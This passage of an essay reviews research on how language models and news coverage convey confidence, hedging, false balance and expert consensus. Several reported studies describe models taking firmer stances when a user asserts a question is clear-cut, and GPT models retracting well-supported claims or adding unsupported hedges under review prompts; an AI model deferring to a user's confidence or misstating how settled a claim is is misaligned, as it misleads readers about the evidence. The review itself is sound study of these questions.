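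In an experiment published in July 2026, Liu and Ren used a nearly ideal set of questions for testing this. Their 104 items include 24 textbook facts, 20 policy claims, and 15 each of open-ended social questions, personal trade-offs, matters of taste, and factual claims that look settled but are in dispute. They put each item to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, in five phrasings. In four of these, the user asked for the model's "take", what experts generally hold, the model's personal position, or a map of existing opinions. In the fifth, the user claimed that the answer was fairly clear-cut and asked whether the model agreed.

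Their main measure is stance density. Two other models labelled each sentence of an answer as reporting (stating a fact, citing research or passing on other people's views), as taking a stance (expressing the speaker's own view, even with a hedge) or as filler. If the two labels differed, the sentence counted as filler. Then

stance density = stance sentences / (stance sentences + reporting sentences).

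An answer with three stance sentences, five reporting sentences and a closing pleasantry has a stance density of 3/8, or 0.375, because the pleasantry isn't counted. In one of Liu and Ren's examples, about experts and policy decisions, the model GLM-5 scored 0.375 when the prompt asked for its take, 0.4 when the prompt asked for a personal position, and 0.6 when the user called the matter clear-cut.

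They also counted phrases such as "I think" and "in my view". When the prompt asked for a take, most models used almost none of these, yet on average between 27% and 48% of the classified sentences in their answers took a stance. A reader who relied on such phrases to tell opinions from reports would have missed nearly all the opinions, so the earlier worry about value judgements that look like findings is more than hypothetical.

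The models' tone changed with the phrasing of the prompt. Stance density fell nearly to zero when the prompt asked what experts hold or what opinions exist. It rose when the prompt asked for the model's own position instead of the experts', by amounts ranging from 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.55 for Gemma 3 27B. Several models took more stances when the user was confident than when the user politely asked for a personal view. However, this experiment varied the phrasing of the same question, while the complaint about an even tone concerns different questions phrased the same way.

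Liu and Ren's items could have covered that case too, if they had published results by category. Averages can't show whether a model treats some categories differently. Suppose one model takes a stance in 40% of its classified sentences on every item, while another never does so on the 24 textbook facts and does so 52% of the time on the other 80 items. Both average 40%, although only the second treats facts differently from the rest. Liu and Ren call the missing breakdown the most obvious gap in their analysis, and nobody else can fill it from the files they released, which don't contain the labelled answers. They do report that every model shifted on some items and none shifted on others. The items evidently mattered, but this doesn't show whether the textbook facts were the ones on which no model shifted.

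Even a full breakdown would answer only part of the question. Stance density shows where a model offers opinions, but not whether it states claims more firmly when they are settled. "Vaccines do not cause autism" and "some economists argue that jobs will go" would both count as reporting, although the first commits the writer fully and the second hardly at all. Asking "what is your take?" also encourages a model to give an opinion rather than a neutral answer.

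### Disputed inventions

There is better evidence that models don't use a flat, confident voice for everything. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, in 12 languages, who deserves credit for 21 inventions and discoveries, such as the radio, the telephone and printing with movable type, that have rival claimants from different countries. A language model classified 60.5% of the 75,896 answers as presenting the credit as fully contested, 34.9% as naming a main figure but mentioning a rival or a dispute, and 4.6% as giving one name as settled fact.

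The last figure is more reliable than the first. When another model labelled most of the same answers, the two sets of labels agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer acknowledged any rival, but only 79% on the full three-way scale. Nearly all the disagreements were between "partly contested" and "fully contested". Still, a model that could only use a flat tone would have named one inventor without mentioning a rival far more often than 4.6% of the time.

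However, most of the questions revealed that the credit was disputed. Only 252 of the 1,380 prompts were open questions ("Who invented X?"), one per dispute in each language. The rest named two rivals ("Who invented X, A or B?"), so a model could infer that people disagree while knowing little of the history. A larger problem is that all 21 credits are disputed, so a model that calls every credit contested, whether or not it is, would have got a perfect score. The experiment is therefore evidence against one kind of even tone, the flat voice, but it doesn't test the two-sided template.

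The answers also varied with the language of the question, which has nothing to do with the state of historical research. Models mentioned the Russian physicist Alexander Popov in 85% of their Russian answers about the radio and in about half of those in other languages. The share of answers mentioning Bi Sheng, a Chinese pioneer of movable type, was 19 percentage points higher in Chinese, and the share mentioning the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont was 15 points higher in Portuguese. Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers appeared in at least 98% of answers whatever the language. After adjusting for answer length and other factors, Guey and colleagues estimate that asking in the language associated with a claimant raises the odds of a mention by about 80%, which would take a claimant from half of all answers to about 64%.

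Two people can both read a balanced answer about the radio and come away with different ideas of who the parties to the dispute are, so an answer can present a question as contested and still describe the dispute badly.

### Claims that grow and claims that shrink

When models summarise research, they often make a finding sound more general than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who or what it applied to, used the present tense instead of reporting what happened in the study, or turned a result into a recommendation. In one abstract, researchers reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type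 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarised this as showing that the drug is an effective and safe treatment option for them, leaving out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

The table gives the share of texts with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. The right-hand column shows the results when the researchers told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
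|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude worse. Among the recent models, only Claude and ChatGPT-4.5 wrote summaries that stayed fairly close to the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee then compared three of the systems with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for a journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

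A broader claim isn't always false, and the researchers didn't check whether the wider conclusions were true. Many of those conclusions also kept a "may" or a "suggests". The researchers tested even the newest models in March 2025. Still, erring toward broader claims can misrepresent how contested a question is. Leaving out the details of one trial does little harm if twenty trials have found the same thing, but if there has been only one, the omission makes an open question sound closed. A reader of the summary can't tell which is the case.

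In a 2026 study in *BMJ Open*, researchers looked for the reverse error, false balance, among other things, in 250 chatbot answers to health questions. They used deliberately leading prompts, a sensible way to test whether a chatbot gives in to a user who is pushing towards a bad answer. Because such prompts are a poor test of how it answers someone who just wants to know, the study can't provide a rate of false balance for ordinary use.

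Recent GPT models also tend to weaken claims in some circumstances. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-6-astra added many unsupported qualifications to paragraphs when the prompt said they had to survive peer review, but almost none when it only polished them. When the researchers asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning review, it still added about 80% as many. The effect was strongest when the prompt told the model to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise.

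They also had models criticise a paragraph as a reviewer would and then revise it. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted about 1%. For example, a statement that a network "has better stability properties" became an explicit refusal to claim this. The paragraph and the evidence behind it were the same throughout, but the level of commitment changed with the request.

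The retractions were somewhat selective, though. Two doctoral students checked a sample against the full papers. The model had changed all 20 claims that both students considered overstated or contradicted by the results, and both agreed with those changes. It had also changed four claims that both considered well supported. So GPT-6-astra can, to some extent, tell weak claims from strong ones, even from a single paragraph. If such a model used the same tone for both, that would be due more to habit than to an inability to tell them apart.

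### Neutral answers and partisan judgements

The models that Radharapu and colleagues tested were mostly neutral on questions without a consensus, but took sides when they had to judge other models' arguments. Their neutrality depended partly on the options in the prompt. In an early trial, GPT-4o often picked a side when it could answer freely. It became more neutral when the prompt listed neutrality as an option, so the researchers listed it in the main experiment. People don't normally offer that option when they ask chatbots about subjects such as assisted dying.

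As judges, the models had some odd preferences. They tended to favour "no" on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary tract infections, where the research is mixed, and watching sport on television because it is convenient. When two copies of a model debated the question first, the verdict was still less neutral than the model's direct answers on most kinds of question. Neutrality fell most when a judge simply compared two arguments. On the questions where the researchers knew how a group of people had divided, the judges with the most consistent preferences matched those divisions least well.

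All five models are old, and the benchmark has the same weakness as the study of inventions: its questions are ones the researchers considered open. Still, it shows that a model's calm, balanced answer to a question poorly predicts how the model will handle that question in another role. Someone who pastes in two essays on the minimum wage and asks which is better may get a verdict on a dispute that the same model would have described as unresolved if asked directly.

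### An audit of missing hedges

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, describe a set of tasks that compares controversial topics with settled ones, a comparison the other studies lack. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, were mainly interested in a statistical problem. A few striking chatbot answers can easily look like a pattern, and many such patterns disappear when someone checks them. The team developed a method that limits the share of false alarms and tried it on five subjects, including hedging.

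In the hedging task, Gemini 3.5 Flash searched for contested subjects that GPT-4o mini discusses without any hedging words. The instructions suggested questions such as whether seed oils cause inflammation and what caused the collapse of Bronze Age societies. A subject counted if GPT-4o mini used no hedges in significantly more than a third of its answers. The researchers then retested each proposed subject with 100 new questions.

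One search method, which based its questions on earlier answers, produced an average of 7.5 candidate patterns per run, of which about five held up. There are evidently some contested subjects on which GPT-4o mini often leaves out every hedge on the list. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits also produced an average of 7.5 candidate patterns per run, but on average fewer than one held up, so asking a chatbot whether it hedges enough on controversial topics is unlikely to be informative.

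These are counts of patterns in the output of one small model from 2024. The audit shows that a proper comparison of hedging on controversial and settled topics is feasible, but the published results don't include one. Counting words can also miss explicit statements of disagreement, since "historians disagree about this" may contain no hedge, depending on the list of hedging words, even though it tells readers that the question is contested.

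### Why training might separate tone from evidence

In these experiments, the models' commitment often changed with the phrasing, language or role, even though the evidence about the question stayed the same. Training that rewards how an answer sounds could cause these changes.

Developers commonly train a model on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which one the raters will choose, and they then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable*, the 2024 study in which people trusted answers that began with "I am certain", also examined such preference data and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Training on their choices would therefore discourage a model from hedging.

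This doesn't fully explain an even tone. If raters penalized every hedge equally but also rewarded hedges on doubtful claims, a model would hedge less overall but still hedge more about the minimum wage than about vaccines. The difference would disappear only if raters treated deserved and undeserved hedges alike, which they probably do when they don't know the subject. The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and raters with the same difficulty can't reliably reward the hedges that are deserved.

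Peters and Chin-Yee suspect the same process behind the broad summaries, because raters may prefer confident and widely applicable answers to precise ones. They note that most of the newer models generalised more than the older ones, and that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, generalised less than ChatGPT-4o. This is weak evidence, since the models differ in many other ways. A simpler factor also matters, because models generalised much less when the researchers turned down the setting that controls how random the output is.

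Later work suggests that the pressure can also favour hedging. Liao and colleagues had two AI models review paragraphs and score them out of ten. Rewrites that tried to anticipate a reviewer's concerns scored between 0.7 and 1.3 points higher than versions that had only been polished. When another model cut just the unsupported qualifications from 144 of the rewrites, the average score fell by 0.8. Some of that drop may reflect lost content, but the reviewing models do seem to score qualified text higher. But four human readers found GPT-6-astra's cautious versions harder to read than the polished ones and thought the authors less certain (3.4 against 4.4 on a five-point scale), although they understood both equally well.

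Radharapu and colleagues note that developers increasingly use models in place of human raters. The raters of 2024 may have taught models to sound sure, and AI judges could now be teaching them to sound careful. That would be consistent with the increase in unsupported qualifications from GPT-5.4 onwards, since earlier versions had hardly any. But Liao and colleagues could observe only what the models wrote, and they leave the cause open. Either bias would be a problem because the reward would depend on a preference for one kind of wording and not on how settled the question is.

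Companies' choices seem to matter more than a model's ability. In Liu and Ren's experiment, which included two models from the same company, stance density rose by only 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but by 0.38 for the smaller and cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Liu and Ren conclude that models differ in how strongly their developers have trained them to behave as tools without views.

Some misplaced confidence may come from the text available to models. Many research articles are behind paywalls, so a model may have to rely mainly on their abstracts. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate the strength of the main claim in the abstract, discussion and conclusion of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion, where authors usually deal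 with objections and limitations. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. A model that had learned from abstracts would therefore be more likely to overstate results in chemistry or health care than in sociology.

Thelwall didn't test whether models pass this confidence on to users. Encouragingly, he found that GPT-OSS 120B rated claims as strongest in the mathematical journal and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. A model can evidently detect differences in how firmly researchers in different fields state their claims, though its own answers may not preserve those differences.

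The evidence that models mute emotion is more straightforward. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, gave four models about 23,000 posts on climate change from Twitter and Reddit. The models either replied to a post or continued it as if they were its author, and a separate program classified the emotion in each text. All four models' texts were less emotionally intense than the original posts. Google's Gemma gave neutral replies to more than half of the posts that expressed anger, fear, joy or another emotion. It kept somewhat more of the emotion when it continued posts, but only 34% of its continuations of angry posts were angry.

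Some of this muted emotion is to be expected, since people also often try to sound calm when they reply to a furious stranger. The models' replies were compared with the posts, not with human replies to them. The models are also old, and none of them was answering a question. Most importantly, a reply that shows little emotion can still state its claims with any degree of firmness. The only reason to connect emotion with firmness is the earlier finding that GPT-4, when told to make a passage neutral, sometimes weakened its claims as well as its adjectives.

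### A test that would settle the matter

A more direct test would measure what readers learn from the answers. Researchers would choose questions on which surveys have shown how experts divide, and have a model answer each of them in its usual voice. They would then ask readers who don't know the subject what share of experts they think accept the majority view, and fit a straight line to the results:

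reader's estimate = a + b × actual share.

The slope, b, measures how much readers' estimates of expert agreement change with the actual level of agreement. If b is 1, readers' estimates are 10 points higher for a question with 10 points more agreement among experts. If b is 0, readers think every question is equally contested. The numbers below are invented.

| Experts who accept the majority view | Faithful (b = 1) | Flat (b = 0) | Compressed (b = 0.4) | Too low throughout (b = 1) |
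|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 75% | 67% | 45% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 73% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% | 75% | 83% | 85% |

In the flat column, readers' estimates are right on average but don't change with the actual level of agreement. The last column has a perfect slope, but its readers underestimate agreement by 10 points on every question, so researchers would need to report the average error as well as the slope. My guess is that real models fall in the compressed column, but the studies so far aren't enough to confirm it.

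The statements need careful wording because it can change the slope of readers' guesses against the true shares. Suppose the researchers used statements that 5%, 45%, 55% and 95% of experts accept, and the model always gave the majority view in the same confident voice. Readers might then guess 15%, 15%, 85% and 85%. The slope would be 0.85, which looks nearly faithful, even though readers have learned only which side is ahead and can't tell the two settled questions from the two disputed ones. If the researchers reword the statements so that most experts accept each one, the true shares become 95%, 55%, 55% and 95%, the guesses are all 85%, and the slope drops to 0.

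Many readers already know that scientists reject a link between vaccines and autism, and would give a high figure after reading almost anything. A control group that sees no answers would show how steep the slope is without them. Another group could read the same answers with an added sentence about how experts divide, which would show how much an explicit statement improves on the model's usual tone.

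Errors in the expert surveys would make any model look flatter than it is. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, and the surveys have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5, the expected slope for a perfectly faithful model is

15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.9.

That is tolerable if the questions cover a wide range of agreement. Disagreements about values need a different measure, because the share of doctors who support assisted dying, for example, isn't what a reader most needs to know. Researchers could instead ask readers whether they think better evidence would end the dispute.

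None of the studies above ran this test, and most involved no readers. Juanchich and colleagues asked people how many of 100 scientists would agree with a forecast, but they compared different wordings of the same forecast and had no actual split among scientists to check the estimates against. Steyvers and colleagues had nearly the right design, with readers judging a model's ordinary answers against a known standard, but that standard was whether the answer was correct. Their experiment would become this test if it replaced the exam questions with questions from surveys of economists or doctors, and asked readers how much those experts agree instead of whether the answer is correct.

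## What false balance, stated consensus and stated disagreement do to beliefs

Long before chatbots, researchers who study the news began asking readers how much they thought experts agreed. They have mostly tested three kinds of text: articles that give both sides of a settled question, messages that state how many experts agree, and reports that admit experts disagree. Most of these texts imitate newspaper articles, television debates or public information campaigns, so applying the results to chat requires some argument. But the experiments measure readers' beliefs about the state of the field, which most research on hedges leaves out.

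### How often newspapers balanced settled questions

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of 636 randomly sampled news stories, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to warming. About 53% of these gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations could explain the rise in temperature. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach the researchers thought came closest to the science.

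Some of that balance reflected real uncertainty in the science. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said that the warming so far might be largely natural, and it first reported a "discernible" human influence in 1995. An article that gave both explanations was therefore much closer to the science in 1990 than it would have been in 2002. Boykoff and Boykoff found a significant gap between newspaper coverage and the science in every year from 1990, so their standard was probably too strict for the early years.

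They also counted newspaper coverage of policy decisions, and treated balance between mandatory and voluntary measures as a departure from scientific consensus. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that reporting on the science had a false balance problem, but objects that the paper confuses scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. This criticism is fair, because climate researchers can estimate what a voluntary scheme would achieve, but whether to compel people is partly a question of values. On such questions, a balanced article may be the accurate one.

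Later counts found much less false balance on climate. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers across five countries, and judged that 90% accurately represented the human contribution to climate change. On vaccines and autism, The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013) quotes figures from a study by Christopher Clarke, who classed 60% of British and 49% of American newspaper articles from 1998 to 2006 as balanced. Clarke's definition included articles that mentioned neither view, so not all of these articles set one side against the other.

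False balance can return when a politician makes a new claim. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, criticises news coverage of a September 2025 US government announcement for presenting the president's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

### How a balanced article changes what readers think experts believe

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, gave each of 327 people one of four news articles. One presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only the claims against, one presented only the claims for, and one covered an unrelated topic. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

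The results fit an explanation in which the balanced article makes readers think medical experts are divided, and this belief makes them less certain about vaccines. Grice's account predicts that readers will infer such a division from the article. But the evidence for this explanation is a correlation between two answers from the same people, and someone who has started to doubt vaccines may also start to assume that experts doubt them.

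False balance may also affect what people do. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), 320 undergraduates read similar articles, and those who read the falsely balanced one were less inclined to have their future children vaccinated. They only stated an intention, and most were probably years away from making the decision.

The effects of false balance seem fairly small. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) used earlier research on false balance to choose a target effect of d = 0.34 when planning their experiments in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.34 means that a random member of the higher-scoring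 group will outscore a random member of the other about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

### When readers can see the actual count

A reader whose only knowledge of vaccines comes from a balanced article can reasonably conclude that experts are divided. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people would conclude the same when they could see exactly how expert opinion was split.

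In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics, along with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, both labelled as such.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random panellists share an opinion |
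|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would noticeably reduce low-skilled workers' chances of finding a job | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

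The last column gives the chance that Koehler asked participants to estimate, calculated here from Koehler's percentages. For the carbon tax, it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 0.87.

People who read the two comments distinguished less between the statements economists agreed on and those they were split on. Nearly all of the change was on the carbon tax and taxi fares, where the comments made readers think economists agreed less. These readers were also less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the minimum wage and automation, because economists were split on those questions. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments had no effect on perceived agreement.

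The result was clearest when Koehler asked people how much the panel agreed. It was weaker when they estimated the chance that two economists would share an opinion, and it wasn't statistically significant when they predicted how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement.

Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, and estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Reading excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review made them worse at separating good films from mediocre ones, with effects of d = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention.

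The changes were small in points. The average gap between good and mediocre films shrank from 35.4 to 34.3 in the first experiment, from 33.2 to 32.8 in the second and from 35.1 to 30.5 in the third. People's general impression of how much the critics agreed changed much more. In the third experiment, the average agreement rating was 3.6 among people who saw only the counts and 2.5 among those who also read opposing excerpts, a difference of about one standard deviation. Some participants may have been rating the two excerpts they had just read rather than the critics as a whole.

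This is important for the proposal to keep the tone even and state the difference in words. Suppose an assistant adds "nearly all experts reject a link" to the original vaccine specimen but keeps the sentence for campaigners and the sentence for scientists. Koehler's readers had better information than that, and the balanced layout still made them see less agreement. An accurate number does most to correct readers' impression of expert agreement, but the layout can undo part of that correction. The rewritten vaccine answer avoids this problem by adding the missing statement and dropping the two-sided layout.

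Koehler suggests several explanations. People may forget to allow for how the comments were selected, as when an interview with one cruel prison guard lowers their opinion of guards in general. Seeing two positions may make them think of two camps and move their estimates towards an even split. Or the conflict may make them feel less sure of everything. Koehler thinks it less likely that the comments just distracted people from the numbers, because two typical excerpts that didn't conflict had a weaker effect.

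### Weight-of-evidence statements and other corrections

A weight-of-evidence statement indicates where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. The percentages in Koehler's experiments were an exact form of this statement. He cites several earlier experiments in which such statements reduced the effect of a balanced article, and one in which a vague statement that an expert held a minority view didn't completely remove that effect. In another, on vaccines and autism, a numerical statement worked better with a photograph of one or more scientists who represented the majority.

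In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a mainstream view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Readers gave the contrarians less weight when they also saw a statement emphasising the broader consensus, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*.

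A consensus statement can also lose most of its effect if a direct denial appears with it. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* showed people the consensus figure alongside a real petition claiming that no such consensus exists, and the petition cancelled most of the figure's effect. Warning people about the misinformation preserved up to two-thirds of that effect.

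Schmid and colleagues tested two corrections on 887 people, mostly German university students. Participants read about a vaccine against an invented disease, then watched a mock television debate in which a speaker attacked the vaccine's safety and the honesty of the health authorities. Some versions had three supporters of vaccination and three opponents, while others had five supporters and one opponent. The five-to-one version is close to due weight, since the number of speakers on each side reflects the state of opinion.

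The debate made people less favourable to the vaccine, and having more supporters than opponents did not reliably prevent this, even when all the supporters spoke. In the two larger experiments, at least 80% of participants correctly recalled the number of supporters, so most had noticed the imbalance. A short explanation of false balance before the debate helped, but the effect was small and was not significant for general attitudes in the last experiment. A direct rebuttal from a supporter helped more.

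These results are some evidence that giving views space in proportion to their support doesn't correct readers' impressions. But Schmid and colleagues measured attitudes to a vaccine and didn't ask participants what they thought experts believed. The five-to-one debate might have given participants a more accurate idea of expert opinion without making them less afraid of the vaccine.

### What "97% of climate scientists agree" changes

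A consensus message states how many experts accept a claim, usually without giving the evidence for it. Many people could learn a lot from one. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that in several studies the public put the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming at between 57% and 67% on average, when the real figure is about 97%.

Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model in 2015 to explain how such a message might influence people. In the model, a reader who learns the figure raises their estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate makes them more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. These changes then increase their support for public action. Perceived agreement is the "gateway" because the other changes depend on it. The team's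 experiment on 1,104 Americans supported the model, as did another in 2019 on 6,301.

The model implies that effects shrink at each step, because the total effect is the product of the steps. To take invented numbers, suppose the message raises perceived agreement by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived agreement raises belief by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises support for action by 0.3. Then support rises by

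0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations.

In experiments, telling people that scientists agree raises their estimate of that agreement more than their own belief in the claim. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022). One exposure to a consensus message raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. The results for climate change and genetically modified food were very similar, but there were too few experiments on vaccination to draw a conclusion.

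Most earlier studies had used American participants. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people in 27 countries. About a third read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and another third read a control message. The right-hand column below shows each effect as the chance that a random person who read the consensus message scores higher than a random person who didn't, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

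| Outcome | Effect (d) | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 63.0% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 52.8% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 51.7% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51.4% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 50.6% |

The effect on support was too small to distinguish from zero. A final group also read that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but this didn't increase worry or support further, perhaps because participants had already guessed that figure fairly accurately. The samples weren't representative, since about two-thirds of participants had a university degree.

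These results look much better for telling people how much experts agree than for winning support for climate policy, where they are disappointing. An assistant that improved its users' estimates of expert agreement by half a standard deviation, and hardly changed their views on policy, would inform them without steering them much.

Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, found that messages with a number raised Americans' estimates of scientific agreement more than messages without one. This is a reason to prefer "97%" to "most scientists", at least where agreement has been measured.

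A consensus message can sometimes change behaviour as well. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes a large Czech study that told people 90% of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, when the public's most common guess was 50%. People who learned the real figure were more likely to get vaccinated over the following months. Perhaps this worked because the public's guess was so far off and getting vaccinated is simple. Someone who trusts their doctor can act on the information at once, whereas supporting a carbon tax involves costs and priorities on which climate scientists have no special authority.

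### The objections of Kahan and Pearce

Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs about science, reanalysed the data from the 2015 gateway experiment and called its result an illusion. He pointed out in 2017 that people who read the consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or support for action. The original paper had reported links between changes in perceived agreement and changes in belief, but not this comparison.

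Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the model predicts an indirect effect, which can exist even when the overall difference between groups is too small to detect. The invented example above shows how small that difference could be. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03, researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group, far more than in any experiment described here. Kahan was right that the 2015 experiment hadn't established an overall effect on belief or support, but this didn't refute the model. The larger studies since then weakly support the step from perceived agreement to belief and leave the last step, to policy support, in doubt.

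It is also uncertain whether perceived scientific agreement comes before belief. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, Kerr and Wilson (2018) told psychology students about the scientific consensus on climate change and genetically modified food, and found results consistent with the gateway model for both. But in another 2018 study, they followed 356 students for five months and found that perceived agreement didn't predict later belief. Among liberal students, belief predicted later estimates of agreement. People may partly infer what scientists think from what they already believe.

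Kahan argues more broadly that people defend the position of their own political group, so a consensus message would fail with the people it needs to reach. Većkalov and colleagues found little sign of this. People on the political right, and people who distrusted climate scientists, raised their estimates of scientific agreement at least as much as others did, probably because their initial estimates were lower.

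Some readers resent being told what 97% of scientists think. Rode (2022) notes that one study found this resentment reduced support for climate policy, but that the study didn't report whether the message lowered support overall. The overall effect could still be positive, since a message can annoy some readers and inform others. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues emphasise in *Learning from and about scientists* that readers may also change their opinion of the scientists. Someone who is convinced that climate change is a hoax and learns that nearly all climate scientists accept it could conclude either that the scientists are right or that they are all part of the hoax.

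In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017), Warren Pearce and colleagues made a different objection, that the 97% figure covers only the narrow claim that humans are warming the planet, not how dangerous this is or what to do about it. In their view, stressing the consensus makes it look as though scientists have already settled political choices. John Cook, who led one of the studies behind the figure, replied that opponents of climate policy had deliberately spread doubt about scientific agreement, so communicators couldn't ignore it. Both points seem right. A figure for expert agreement is useful if the answer states exactly what the experts agree on. Otherwise, readers may think the figure also measures agreement on policies such as a carbon tax.

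### What it costs to admit that experts disagree

If stating agreement makes readers more confident, stating disagreement might make them less so. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants. It distinguishes disagreement among experts from gaps in knowledge ("more research is still needed"), numerical ranges ("7–15 cm"), and the general possibility that any scientific finding might change. Most of the harmful effects came from experiments on disagreement, which never had a positive effect, while numerical ranges never had a negative effect.

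A "negative" effect in this review means that readers believed the message less, thought it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. This is a poor measure of the harm done by reporting disagreement. If a reader learns that economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and becomes less sure that it does, that would count as a negative effect, even though the reader's view is now more accurate. A better measure is whether readers lose trust in a source that admits disagreement.

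*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) measured belief and trust separately across 43 articles. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with asterisks marking those that were statistically significant or borderline.

| What the message admits | Perceived uncertainty | Credibility | Attitude to the claim or proposal |
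|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among experts or studies | 0.41* | −0.08 | −0.12* |
| Gaps in knowledge | 0.29* | 0.09* | −0.05 |
| Ranges and margins of error | 0.13* | −0.06 | −0.15* |

Readers clearly noticed when a message reported disagreement, and they became slightly less favourable to what it said. The loss of credibility was too small to distinguish from zero, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.02. Two of the newer studies found that presenting opposing scientific views could improve credibility or attitudes, so Gustafson and Rice's conclusion that it "never" does no longer holds. The estimate of how margins of error affect attitudes also conflicts with their review, but it comes from only three effects.

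Trust may be more fragile on some subjects. Across all types of uncertainty, Guo and colleagues found a small loss of credibility on health topics but none on the environment or technology. They also found a loss in countries that score high on discomfort with uncertainty, such as Japan and South Korea, but most of those samples came from one international study.

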